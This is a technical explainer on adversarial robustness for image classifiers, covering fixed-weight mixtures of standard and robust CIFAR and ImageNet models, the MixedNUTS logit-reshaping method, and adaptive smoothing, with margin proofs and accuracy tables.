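Bai and colleagues compared the two options on three pairs of CIFAR-10 models: two ResNet-18s under ℓ∞ attack, a ConvNeXt-T with a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34, and two ResNet-18s under ℓ2 attack. For each pair, mixing probabilities with a constant factor gave the best combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. All three mixtures could halve the robust model's error rate on clean images while keeping 80% of its accuracy under attack.

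The final step is to take the logarithm of the mixed probabilities. This doesn't change the prediction, but it matters for testing because most attack software expects logits and applies softmax to its input. Softmax turns the logarithms back into the mixed probabilities. If it were applied to the probabilities themselves, it would flatten them, turning 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, which can cause gradient masking.

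### The margin the robust model needs

Bai and colleagues prove exactly how confident the robust model has to be. Let α be at least 1/2, and let y be the class that the robust model predicts for x. Suppose that at every point within the perturbation budget, the robust model's probability for y exceeds its probability for any other class by at least

(1 − α) / α

Then the mixture also predicts y at every point within the budget.

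The proof takes one line. At any such point, for any other class i,

f_y − fᵢ = (1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ) ≥ (1 − α)(−1) + α · (1 − α)/α = 0

The first term can't fall below −(1 − α), because the standard model's probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The second is at least 1 − α by assumption. A sum of exactly zero would allow a tie, so the margin should be slightly above the threshold. The result guarantees only that the mixture agrees with the robust model, not that y is correct.

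| Mixing weight α | Required margin |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.52 | 0.923 |
| 0.55 | 0.818 |
| 0.60 | 0.667 |
| 0.70 | 0.429 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.111 |

Below 0.5, the required margin would be greater than 1, which is impossible.

In one example, α = 0.6, so the robust model needs a margin of 0.667. Under attack, the robust model gives the true class a probability of 0.85 and a wrong class 0.10, while the standard model gives that wrong class 1.0.

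| | Robust model (weight 0.6) | Standard model (weight 0.4) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Wrong class | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The robust model's margin is 0.75, and the mixture is correct. If the attack instead reduced the robust model's probabilities to 0.78 and 0.15, the margin would be 0.63, just under the threshold. The totals would then be 0.468 and 0.490, so the mixture would be wrong.

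The second case shows why the bound is tight. If the robust model's margin falls below the threshold at some point within the budget, a standard model that assigns probability 1 to the runner-up class there will change the prediction. A weaker condition would require some assumption about the standard model, and real standard models come close to this worst case. Under AutoAttack, the standard ResNet-18 discussed below misclassified every image, with an average margin of 0.986.

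It still matters which wrong class the attacker makes the standard model predict, and the best attack pushes both models towards the same one. The robust model's margin is its lead over its second choice, and its lead over any other class is at least as large. If the attack makes the standard model certain of one of those other classes, the robust model can more easily outweigh it.

### Correcting mistakes on clean images

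If both models classify an image correctly, the mixture does too at any weight, because both score the true class highest and so does their weighted average. The mixture's clean accuracy therefore depends on the images that at least one model gets wrong, mostly those that only the standard model gets right.

Suppose the robust model misclassifies a clean image, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.68 and the true class 0.25. The standard model gives the wrong class 0.01 and the true class 0.98. With α = 0.6 again, the true class gets 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.542 and the wrong class gets 0.412. The mixture classifies the image correctly, even though the standard model has the smaller weight.

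If the robust model had instead given the wrong class 0.90 and the true class 0.05, the totals would have been 0.544 for the wrong class and 0.422 for the true one. The standard model can't correct a mistake that the robust model makes this confidently.

The same threshold applies here as under attack. If the standard model gives the true class probability 1, the mixture is correct as long as the robust model's probability for its top wrong class exceeds its probability for the true class by less than (1 − α)/α. This gap equals the robust model's margin only if the true class is its second choice. The MixedNUTS paper (Bai et al.) uses the margin in all cases, which is slightly too optimistic. With α = 0.7, suppose the robust model gives two wrong classes 0.50 and 0.45, and the true class 0.05. Its margin is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.429. But if the standard model gives the true class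 probability 1, the mixture gives that class 0.335 and the first wrong class 0.350, so its prediction is wrong.

A good weight therefore sets the threshold below the robust model's confidence in most of its correct predictions under attack and above its confidence in most of its mistakes on clean images. Such a weight exists only if the robust model is usually more confident in those correct predictions than in those mistakes.

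### Measured margins

In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured these margins on CIFAR-10 for a standard ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one, at an attack budget of 8/255. The attacks in the table target each model separately.

| Images | Standard model: accuracy | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Robust model: accuracy | Margin when right | Margin when wrong |
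|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | none right | 0.986 | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust model's average margin is 0.774 when it is correct under AutoAttack, but only 0.434 when it is wrong on clean images. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. With α = 0.6, the threshold of 0.667 lies between the medians, so more than half of the robust model's correct predictions under attack are confident enough to outweigh a completely fooled standard model, and the standard model has a chance of correcting more than half of the robust model's clean mistakes.

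AutoAttack normally discards perturbations that fail to change the prediction, so Bai and colleagues modified it to keep the one with the smallest margin for each image. They used only its two APGD attacks, because the other two were slow and fooled no further images. A stronger attack might find smaller margins, so the measured margins don't prove that the mixture is robust. A proof requires a robust model whose margin has a guaranteed lower limit for every perturbation within the budget, and some types of model have such a guarantee.

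Standard models show the opposite pattern. The one in the table is more confident when it misclassifies a PGD example (0.998) than when it classifies a clean image correctly (0.982). A mixture that always used the more confident model's prediction would therefore often use the wrong model under attack.

The pattern holds for more than one ResNet-18. Bai and colleagues examined robust models with different architectures and training losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in the MixedNUTS experiments. They put all the logits on a common scale before comparing margins. Every model had a higher median margin when right than when wrong, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The CIFAR models had very small margins when wrong, so another class was nearly as probable as the predicted one. The ImageNet models had larger margins overall.

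### What happens near a weight of one half

If the robust model's weight α is below 0.5 and an attack makes the standard model assign probability 1 to a wrong class, the mixture is also wrong. The wrong class gets at least 1 − α, and the true class gets at most α. The mixture then has almost no robustness, however good the robust model is.

Bai and colleagues varied α for the two ResNet-18s and attacked each mixture with 20-step PGD, using the gradient of the whole mixture. Around α = 0.5, accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust model's own accuracy. The rise is steep because half of the robust model's correct predictions under attack have margins above 0.933, which is enough for any α above about 0.52. Raising α slightly above 0.5 therefore improves robustness a lot while reducing clean accuracy only a little.

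They also tested perturbations made against only one of the two models. As α increased, the mixture became more accurate on perturbations made against the standard model and less accurate on those made against the robust one. Accuracy fell in the second case because the standard model is often still right on images perturbed to fool only the robust model, and a higher α gives it less weight. Above α = 0.55, neither kind of perturbation was more effective than attacking the whole mixture. This is some evidence against gradient masking, since masked gradients would have weakened the attack on the mixture.

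### Comparison with TRADES and IAAT

TRADES sets its balance between clean and robust accuracy through β. To compare mixing with TRADES directly, Bai and colleagues mixed two TRADES networks with the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture, one trained with β = 0 (ordinary training) and the other with β = 6. They compared the mixtures with single TRADES networks trained with β = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. The results are identical at β = 0 and β = 6, where the models are the same. Between these ends, the mixtures were clearly more accurate under 20-step PGD at the same clean accuracy, and changing the mixing weight α required no training.

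But the TRADES curve has only four points, with none between β = 0.3 and β = 6. Later results from Wu and colleagues with β = 2 suggest that more settings in that range might have made TRADES look better.

The mixture also takes twice the computation of a single TRADES network. In the MixedNUTS experiments, Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network about as large as a mixture and found no improvement over the smaller one on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is a weak control, because they left the training settings unchanged and suspected that those settings didn't suit the larger network.

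Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) is a stronger competitor. In the paper of the same name, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some training images and unnecessarily small for others. They think the balls around images of different classes overlap. The ball around an image of a bird might contain images that look like deer, and forcing the network to label the whole ball "bird" would make it misclassify those deer. Yang and colleagues argued a year later that the balls don't overlap.

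IAAT therefore keeps a separate budget for each training image. In every epoch, it attacks the image with PGD at a slightly larger budget than before. If the network still classifies the image correctly, IAAT adopts the larger budget. Otherwise, it tries the old budget, keeping it if the network is correct and lowering it if not. Training starts with the same fixed budget for all images, usually for ten epochs, because an untrained network fails on almost every image and the budgets would shrink too fast.

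With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues report 91.34% clean accuracy and 46.50% under 100-step PGD, compared with 86.85% and 44.82% for ordinary adversarial training. Another of their tables gives the clean accuracy as 90.67%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 59.58% to 68.80%, and accuracy under attack fell from 25.47% to 24.22%.

Bai and colleagues trained their own IAAT model with the same architecture as the TRADES networks. It had 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The curve for the mixtures passes through that point, so at that level of clean accuracy, mixing is no more accurate under attack than IAAT. Other mixtures on the curve reach about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under attack, which is 3.3 points more on clean images and 3.7 points less under attack. The main advantage of mixing is that its user can choose any point on the curve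 without training another network.

A better standard model also improves the mixture. Replacing the standard WideResNet with a more accurate ConvNeXt-T of similar size raised the whole curve without any training. The mixture could also use an IAAT model as its robust member.

The same paper also reports a fixed-weight mixture of a standard ResNet-18 and the β = 6 TRADES network. With the weight tuned for 90% clean accuracy, about five points above the TRADES network alone, the mixture had 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The paper lists the weight as 1.763, but a share cannot exceed 1. The figure is probably log(α/(1 − α)), a scale the paper uses elsewhere, which would make α about 0.85.

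### When the robust model is confident in its mistakes

The gain from mixing depends on the robust model being unsure where it is wrong. A robust model might instead have the same distribution of margins on its correct predictions under attack as on its mistakes on clean images. If 80% of the correct predictions then exceeded the threshold, so would 80% of the mistakes, and the standard model could correct at most 20% of the mistakes. The three pairs that Bai and colleagues tested halved the clean error while keeping 80% of the robustness, because their robust models were less confident in their mistakes on clean images than in their correct predictions under attack.

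A robust model can also make correct predictions with too little confidence. Models built with randomized smoothing often do this when perturbations are large, and Bai and colleagues consider them less suitable for mixing. Keeping their correct predictions would require giving the robust model a weight close to 1, and the standard model could then correct only those mistakes that the robust model makes with tiny margins.

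The plain weighted average has been disappointing on CIFAR-100, where a mixture has most to gain. In the MixedNUTS experiments, Bai and colleagues mixed the CIFAR-100 pair from the table in the first section, and the mixture had 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. It gained only about 2.4 of a possible 16 points of clean accuracy over the robust network alone, and lost nearly three points of robustness. These figures are for a single weight and a small sample, and a lower α would have raised clean accuracy further but lowered robustness. MixedNUTS gets a better result from the same two networks by reshaping the robust model's confidence before mixing.

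Robust accuracy alone is therefore not enough for choosing the robust model. Bai and colleagues recommend comparing how often each candidate is robust with a certain margin. Suppose one model is right on 60% of attacked images but has a margin above 0.667 on only 40%, while another is right on 55% and exceeds that margin on 50%. The first is more accurate under attack when used alone, but the second guarantees more robustness in a mixture with α = 0.6.

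## MixedNUTS: reshaping the robust model's confidence before mixing

A fixed-weight mixture works well only if the robust model is less confident in its mistakes on clean images than in its correct predictions under attack. MixedNUTS ("mixed neural classifiers with nonlinear transformation") widens this difference in confidence by reshaping both models' outputs before averaging them. It leaves the two networks unchanged and adds four numbers, three for reshaping the robust model's logits and one for the mixing weight α. Bai and colleagues find these numbers by search, without any training.

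### Making the standard model's output one-hot

A standard model is often more confident when an attack has fooled it than when it classifies a clean image correctly. MixedNUTS removes this difference in confidence by converting the standard model's output to a one-hot vector, which gives the class with the highest logit a probability of 1 and every other class 0.

This is the extreme case of temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. A T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and as T approaches 0 the output becomes one-hot. Making the standard model's output one-hot gives an attacker almost no advantage, because a fooled standard model already gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. On clean images, it gives the standard model's correct predictions slightly more influence on the mixed output.

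The effect on accuracy is small. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, with clean accuracy held at 82.8%, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.3% with T = 1, 41.4% with T = 0.5 and 41.6% with T = 0. The practical benefit is greater because MixedNUTS needs only a label from the standard model, so any classifier can serve as that model, even one whose weights and probabilities are secret.

### Reshaping the robust model's logits

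For one image, let z be the robust model's list of logits. MixedNUTS computes

u = (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)

v = GELU(u + c)

w = s · sign(v) · |v|ᵖ

h = softmax(w)

where each operation applies to every class separately, apart from the softmax and the mean and standard deviation, which use all the classes of that image.

Normalising puts the logits for all images on the same scale, because the later steps treat large and small logits differently. It also helps slightly by itself. Bai and colleagues compare two three-class outputs, (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1). In the first, all three classes are close, while in the second, only two are. Normalising raises the first margin from 0.035 to 0.51 and lowers the second from 0.049 to 0.033. Close competition between two classes is probably more common when the model is wrong, so normalising usually shifts the margin in the right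 direction. On ImageNet, the mean and standard deviation come from only the 250 highest logits, because the remaining classes add noise.

**Shifting and clamping** remove the classes to which the model assigns little probability. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. For example, GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−3) is −0.004. The constant c is negative, so a class keeps a substantial logit only if its original logit was well above the average.

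**The power p** stretches the remaining differences. With p = 3.57, a value of 2 becomes about 12 and a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.08. The formula applies the power to the absolute value and then restores the sign, because a negative number has no real 3.57th power.

**The scale s** sets how extreme the final probabilities are.

The table shows these steps applied to two invented predictions with the CIFAR-100 settings. Each pair of columns gives the top class and the runner-up. The other 98 classes all have normalised logits below 2.14, so they end up very close to zero.

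| Step | Sure: top | Sure: runner-up | Unsure: top | Unsure: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised logit | 6.00 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| Add c = −2.14 | 3.86 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| GELU | 3.86 | 0.23 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Power p = 3.57 | 124 | 0.005 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Multiply by s = 0.612 | 76 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.013 |

The sure prediction ends with a margin of essentially 1, while the unsure one ends with a margin of 0.006 and probabilities close to the 0.01 that a uniform guess would give each of 100 classes. Ordinary temperature scaling couldn't do this, because it makes all predictions more extreme or all of them less extreme.

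### The decision rule

The mixture adds the one-hot output, with weight 1 − α, to the reshaped probabilities h, with weight α. If the two models choose the same class, so does the mixture. Otherwise, let r be the robust model's class and j the standard model's. Their scores are

r: α h_r

j: (1 − α) + α h_j

No other class can win, because its score is at most that of r. The mixture therefore follows the standard model exactly when

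h_r − h_j < (1 − α) / α

The right-hand side is the margin threshold from the fixed-weight mixture. For that mixture, the condition described the worst case, in which the standard model assigns probability 1 to its predicted class. The standard model now always does this, so the condition determines which model's prediction the mixture follows whenever the two disagree.

| Dataset | s | c | p | α | Threshold |
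|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

Even when the robust model has a weight of 0.986, the standard model can determine the outcome, because the reshaping has pushed many of the robust model's margins below the small threshold this weight sets. In the unsure example above, suppose the standard model predicts one of the other 98 classes, to which the robust model gives a probability of 0.010. The robust model's class scores 0.986 × 0.019 = 0.019 and the standard model's class scores 0.014 + 0.986 × 0.010 = 0.024, so the mixture predicts the standard model's class. In the sure example, the scores are 0.986 and 0.014, so the robust model determines the outcome.

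With the CIFAR-100 settings, the rule is roughly a threshold on the normalised logits. When no other class scores close to the robust model's top class, the mixture follows the robust model only if the top class's normalised logit is at least about 3.4.

### Searching for the four numbers

The ideal search would maximise the mixture's clean accuracy while keeping its robust accuracy above a target. But it would be very slow, because every candidate setting would need its own attack on the whole mixture. Bai and colleagues replace it with a problem that involves only the robust model. They minimise the share of its mistakes on clean inputs that have margins at or above the threshold, while keeping at least a share β of its correct predictions under attack at or above the threshold. When the robust model's margin is above the threshold, the standard model can't overturn its prediction, whether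 right or wrong.

The search runs as follows:

1. Take 1,000 labelled images. Run the robust model on them and save the normalised logits of the images it gets wrong.
2. Attack the robust model once, using the version of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest margin. Save the normalised logits of the perturbed images that it still gets right.
3. List eight candidate values each for s, p and c, which gives 512 combinations.
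4. For each combination, reshape the logits saved in step 2 and compute their margins. Find the value q that a share β of those margins reach or exceed.
5. Reshape the logits saved in step 1 and compute the share of their margins that are at least q.
6. Choose the combination with the lowest share, and set α = 1 / (1 + q).

The last formula comes from setting the threshold (1 − α)/α equal to q. No search over α is needed, because the best α always makes the robustness condition hold with equality. If there were slack, a lower α would raise the threshold and let the standard model correct more mistakes.

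Bai and colleagues set β to 98.5% for both CIFAR sets and 99% for ImageNet. About 430 of the 1,000 CIFAR-100 images survive the attack, so at most six of them can fall below the threshold. The attack takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. Searching the 512 combinations then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. An operator who changes β has to repeat only this search, so adjusting the balance between clean and robust accuracy takes seconds.

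For CIFAR-10, the best s, p and c all lie at the edge of the range searched, so anyone repeating the search might get a slightly better result with a wider range. For CIFAR-100, the stated range for c is −2.5 to −0.4, but eight evenly spaced values include the reported −2.14 only if the range runs from −2.5 to 0. Bai and colleagues have published their code, with a script for building a mixture from other models.

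The search needs the robust model's gradients for step 2. Without them, one could use a black-box attack or borrow settings from a similar model. For three robust CIFAR-10 models, the search gave the same s and c, while p was 4.0 for two of them and 2.71 for the third. The agreement on s and c is weaker evidence for borrowing settings than it seems, because the shared values are the limits of the search range.

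### What the search assumes

The method rests on two stated assumptions:

- If the robust model classifies a clean image correctly, so does the standard model.
- Reshaping the logits doesn't change the class that the robust model predicts.

The first assumption lets the search ignore images that only the robust model gets right. Bai and colleagues regard such images as rare and mostly harmless, because the mixture may still classify them correctly. But if the robust model's margin is below the threshold, the mixture gives the standard model's wrong answer, and the search doesn't count that error.

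The second assumption can fail because GELU doesn't rise everywhere: it dips to −0.17 near −0.75, then climbs back towards zero as its input becomes more negative. The order of the top classes can change only if every shifted logit is negative. In that case, the reshaped logits are all almost equal, so the standard model determines the prediction anyway. Reshaping lowered the robust model's clean accuracy from 93.27% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and left it unchanged on the other two datasets. Badly chosen settings could lower it further, so Bai and colleagues recommend checking the reshaped model's clean accuracy and narrowing the search if it has fallen.

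The proof that the search maximises clean accuracy also requires the robust model's margin to be independent of whether the standard model is right. That assumption is doubtful, since a blurred or ambiguous image will tend to be hard for both models to classify. An easy fix is to count only the mistakes that the standard model would correct in step 5. The search then has to run the standard model on the clean images, and must be repeated if someone replaces that model.

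The single attack in step 2 is a more serious approximation. It looks for the smallest margin of the normalised model, but the reshaped model may have its smallest margin at a different point within the budget. Bai and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 by attacking the reshaped model directly and recalculating. They found that the original threshold was too high to protect 98.5% of the correct predictions in the worst case. A threshold low enough to do so would raise the share of clean mistakes that the standard model couldn't correct from 50.0% to 66.7%.

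### Accuracy beside the robust model alone

The table compares MixedNUTS with its robust member at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The AutoAttack figures for MixedNUTS come from a version of the attack adapted to the mixture.

| Dataset | Clean, robust model | Clean, MixedNUTS | AutoAttack, robust model | AutoAttack, MixedNUTS | Clean points gained per robust point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% | 1.4 |
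| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% | 2.4 |

The paper has two small inconsistencies about these models. Its list of base models swaps the "robust" and "accurate" column headings, and another table gives the ImageNet robust model's clean accuracy as 78.75%, which would make the gain 2.7 points instead of 2.6.

The CIFAR-100 gain agrees well with the search's estimate. If the standard model is right whenever the robust model is, its clean accuracy of 91.38% implies that it is also right on about 65% of the robust model's mistakes. The search found that half of these were correctable, which implies a gain of 8.1 points (half of 65% of the robust model's 24.78% error rate). The measured gain was 7.9 points.

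MixedNUTS trades some robustness for clean accuracy on all three datasets, at rates that vary a lot. On CIFAR-100, it recovers almost half of the clean accuracy gap between the two models and loses 0.87 points of robustness. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it recovers a little over a third of the gap and loses more robustness. Even the CIFAR-10 rate is far better than that of the naive method of using the standard model for a random share of the images, which would gain only 0.07 points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness lost on CIFAR-10, and 0.38 on CIFAR-100.

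Bai and colleagues prefer to compare relative changes in error, and say that the fall in clean error is 6 to 21 times the rise in robust error. Their figures for ImageNet, a 12.14% fall and a 2.62% rise, give a ratio of 4.6, which is below that range. Relative changes also make the trade-off look better than changes in percentage points do, because clean error rates start much lower than robust ones.

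The mixture also keeps slightly less robustness than the target set by β, which is a setting for the search and doesn't guarantee the result. MixedNUTS retains 98.1% of the robust model's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 98.0% on CIFAR-100 and 98.2% on ImageNet, against targets of 98.5%, 98.5% and 99%.

### Which steps produce the gain

The plain weighted average of the same CIFAR-100 pair had 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Making the standard model's predictions one-hot and applying GELU to the robust model's logits, without searching for s, p and c, raised these figures only to 77.9% and 40.4%. With s, p and c chosen by search, MixedNUTS reached 82.8% and 41.6% on the same number of images, so most of the improvement came from choosing these constants well.

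The choice of clamping function matters much less. On CIFAR-100, the share of uncorrectable mistakes was 50.0% with GELU or ReLU and 50.4% without clamping. But without clamping, the search produced powers of about 9 or 10, which can cause numerical errors. On a CIFAR-10 model, the scale was about 10 with ReLU but only 2.59 with GELU. Bai and colleagues chose GELU because its settings were the most moderate.

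### Seen and unseen images

The 1,000 images used for tuning are part of the test set, so the headline accuracies include them. Tuning fits only four numbers, which leaves little room for overfitting, and separate figures for the tuning images and the rest of the test set support this.

| Dataset | Clean, tuning images | Clean, other images | AutoAttack, tuning images | AutoAttack, other images |
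|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.18% | 69.20% | 69.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.80% | 83.11% | 41.60% | 41.82% |
| ImageNet | 82.60% | 81.20% | 60.80% | 57.93% |

The ImageNet mixture is less accurate on unseen images, by 1.4 points on clean images and 2.9 points under attack. Bai and colleagues attribute this to chance, because their ImageNet test has only five images per class. That is plausible, since a robust accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the unseen images give the fairer estimate, which is 57.93% for MixedNUTS on ImageNet.

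Using fewer tuning images can shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. With 300 images, the CIFAR-100 mixture had 83.0% clean accuracy and 41.5% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with 1,000. With 100 images, it had 85.1% and 39.5%, so an operator who asked for 98.5% of the robustness would have received about 92%. Only about 43 of those 100 images would still be classified correctly under attack, and 1.5% of 43 is less than one image, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two correctly classified images with the lowest confidence.

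The 100-image version is useful to compare with the plain weighted average because the two have nearly the same robust accuracy. MixedNUTS is 0.4 points less accurate under attack and 7.5 points more accurate on clean images.

### Cost and the control for size

Running MixedNUTS means running both networks. The reshaping itself adds almost no computation.

| Dataset | Billion operations per image, robust model | Billion operations per image, MixedNUTS | Increase | Parameters, robust model | Parameters, MixedNUTS |
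|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 121 | 151 | 25% | 267 million | 500 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 78 | 108 | 39% | 267 million | 500 million |
| ImageNet | 68 | 137 | 101% | 198 million | 395 million |

Bai and colleagues emphasise the lowest increase in computation, 24.79%. That figure is for CIFAR-10, where the robust network needs an unusually large amount of computation to run. On ImageNet, computation doubles, and the number of parameters roughly doubles on all three datasets.

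Part of the gain might come from using a larger model. To test this, Bai and colleagues compared MixedNUTS with the enlarged TRADES network described in the last section, which matched the mixture in parameters and computation per image. MixedNUTS had a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. But they hadn't adjusted the larger network's training settings for its size, so the comparison doesn't show what a well-trained model that large could do.

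### Later tests and comparisons

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, independently tested MixedNUTS on ImageNet. It had 81.10% clean accuracy and 58.31% under AutoAttack, while a robust Swin-L from the same source as its robust member had 78.18% and 57.26%. The mixture was thus about one point more robust than the single network, whereas Bai and colleagues found it about one point less robust. The single network's scores also differ between the two tests, by more than two points under attack, so the images or their preparation probably differed. The mixture's higher robust accuracy in this test is weak evidence that mixing adds robustness.

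In the same experiments, a weak attack made MixedNUTS look much more robust than it was. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it with 67.55% accuracy, more than nine points above its AutoAttack result. For the Swin-L alone, the difference was only 2.2 points. Anyone comparing a mixture with a single network under PGD would wrongly conclude that the mixture was far more robust.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*) apply fixed-weight mixing to models in which a router chooses among several sub-networks for each input. They combine a standard and a robust model of this kind, with α at least 0.5, and then train the two together. Their robustness bound grows with the robust model's margin, which MixedNUTS enlarges after training. They report that joint training improves both clean and robust accuracy, but it loses the main practical advantage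 of MixedNUTS, which is that it can use networks that are already trained.

In the 2026 VanillaBench comparison, Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with coming closest to the best standard accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, at 4.27 points below it, but that figure matches adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixed classifier with 95.23% clean accuracy. MixedNUTS is 4.31 points below the best, so the two are nearly equal on clean images, and MixedNUTS is 1.65 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

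The strongest competitors to MixedNUTS are now single networks. On CIFAR-10, the larger vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 beats MixedNUTS on both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.6 points less accurate than MixedNUTS on clean images but 2.3 points more accurate under attack. The advantage that MixedNUTS had over single robust models in 2024 has therefore largely disappeared, at least for anyone who has the compute to train such a transformer. MixedNUTS could also use the transformer as its robust member. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's clean accuracy is still nearly nine points below that of the standard ResNet-152, so a mixture of the two has some room to improve if the transformer is also less confident when it is wrong.

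## Adaptive smoothing: setting the mixing weight separately for each input

Adaptive smoothing (AdaSmooth), by Bai and colleagues, trains a third network to choose the mixing weight α for each input. Its name comes from the biased smoothing formula that led to the weighted average, and the method adds no noise to the input. MixedNUTS, a later method, uses one mixing weight for all inputs and reshapes the robust model's confidence to suit that weight.

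### Where the better model changes

No single weight suits every input. The standard model is more accurate on clean images and on images perturbed to fool only the robust model, so α should be low for both. It should be high for images perturbed to fool the standard model.

An attack on the whole mixture could resemble either kind of attack, depending on the weight α. To find where the change happens, Bai and colleagues mixed a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked the mixture with 20-step PGD at many values of α, and ran each model separately on the perturbed images. The robust model was more accurate on these images when α was at most 0.9967, and the standard model was more accurate when α was higher.

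The standard model's share therefore has to fall to about a third of one per cent before the attack leaves most of its accuracy intact. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the robust model. Suppose PGD has reduced the robust model's probability for the true class to 0.001. With α = 0.99, the robust model adds about 0.001 to the mixture's probability for that class, while a standard model that is still right adds almost 0.01. The attack can then raise the loss most by fooling the standard model too.

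At any practical fixed weight, then, it is best to use the robust model for images from an attack on the mixture and the standard model for clean images. Choosing α for each input mostly means telling clean images from attacked ones, except for attacks aimed only at the robust model.

### A perfect weighting function exists

Bai and colleagues prove that some function α(x) would remove the trade-off. The main assumption is that the balls of allowed perturbations around images of different classes don't overlap, so that every point in a ball has one correct label y. The function is

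α(x) = 0 if the standard model classifies x as y, and 1 otherwise

With α = 0 the mixture gives the standard model's answer, and with α = 1 it gives the robust model's. If α is set to whichever value gives the right answer for each input, the mixture is right whenever at least one of the two models is right. Its clean accuracy is then at least that of the standard model, and its robust accuracy at least that of the robust model. Because this choice of α applies at every point in the perturbation ball around each input, an attacker would have to find a perturbation that fools both models at once.

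The theorem gives no way to compute α, because the definition of α uses the correct label, which is what the classifier is supposed to find. With only two classes, anyone who knew α(x) could work out the label by keeping the standard model's answer when α(x) is 0 and switching to the other class when it is 1. Finding the perfect weighting function would then be exactly as hard as building a classifier that is never fooled.

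The theorem also doesn't show that a network can approximate the function well. The perfect α jumps between 0 and 1 wherever the standard model's prediction changes from right to wrong, and that prediction changes often within a small ball. Bai and colleagues answer that the network's task is easier than reproducing these jumps, because even a constant weight between 0 and 1 improves the balance between clean and robust accuracy. This is a fair point, but it rests on their experiments rather than the theorem.

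### The mixing network

The network that sets α is an adapted detector of adversarial examples. Its body is a ResNet-18 with a few changes:

1. Its input is not the image itself but the features that the two base models compute from it. It takes the outputs of the first convolutional layer of each model and joins them together.
2. Partway through, it takes in a further set of features from the second main block of each model. A small extra layer reduces these to the right size.
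3. It ends in a single number t, which a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), converts to a weight between 0 and 1.

The original detector used features from one layer of one model. An attacker can sometimes perturb an image so that its features at a chosen layer look like those of a different image. Taking features from two layers of two models should make this harder.

The base models stay frozen while the mixing network trains. Replacing a base model would presumably require retraining the mixing network, because it depends on that model's features.

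In their final models, Bai and colleagues let α vary only within a narrow range. The range is 0.96 to 1 on CIFAR-10, and 0.84 to 0.99 and 0.815 to 0.915 for their two CIFAR-100 mixtures. They also rescaled the logits to make the standard model more confident and the robust model less confident, which helps explain why the standard model still influences the mixture at such high values of α.

The narrow band limits the damage from an attack on the mixing network. The lowest possible α sets the largest margin the robust model can need, by the same formula as for a fixed weight. For the CIFAR-10 mixture, that margin is 0.04/0.96, or 0.042. If the robust model leads by at least this much at every point within the budget, the mixture gives the robust model's answer whatever the mixing network outputs. The band also limits the benefit, since on CIFAR-10 the choice of α matters only when the robust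 model's lead is below 0.042.

### Training data and loss

The mixing network trains on clean images and on images perturbed to fool the mixture. For the strongest version, Bai and colleagues generated the perturbations with the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack, leaving out FAB and Square Attack to save time. They randomly varied the budget and the number of steps. They also added a term to the attack's objective that rewards lowering α, since an attacker would want the mixture to rely on the standard model. During training, α can take any value from 0 to 1 so that the attacks can fully exploit the mixing network. How well the mixture resists an attack depends on which attacks the network trained on.

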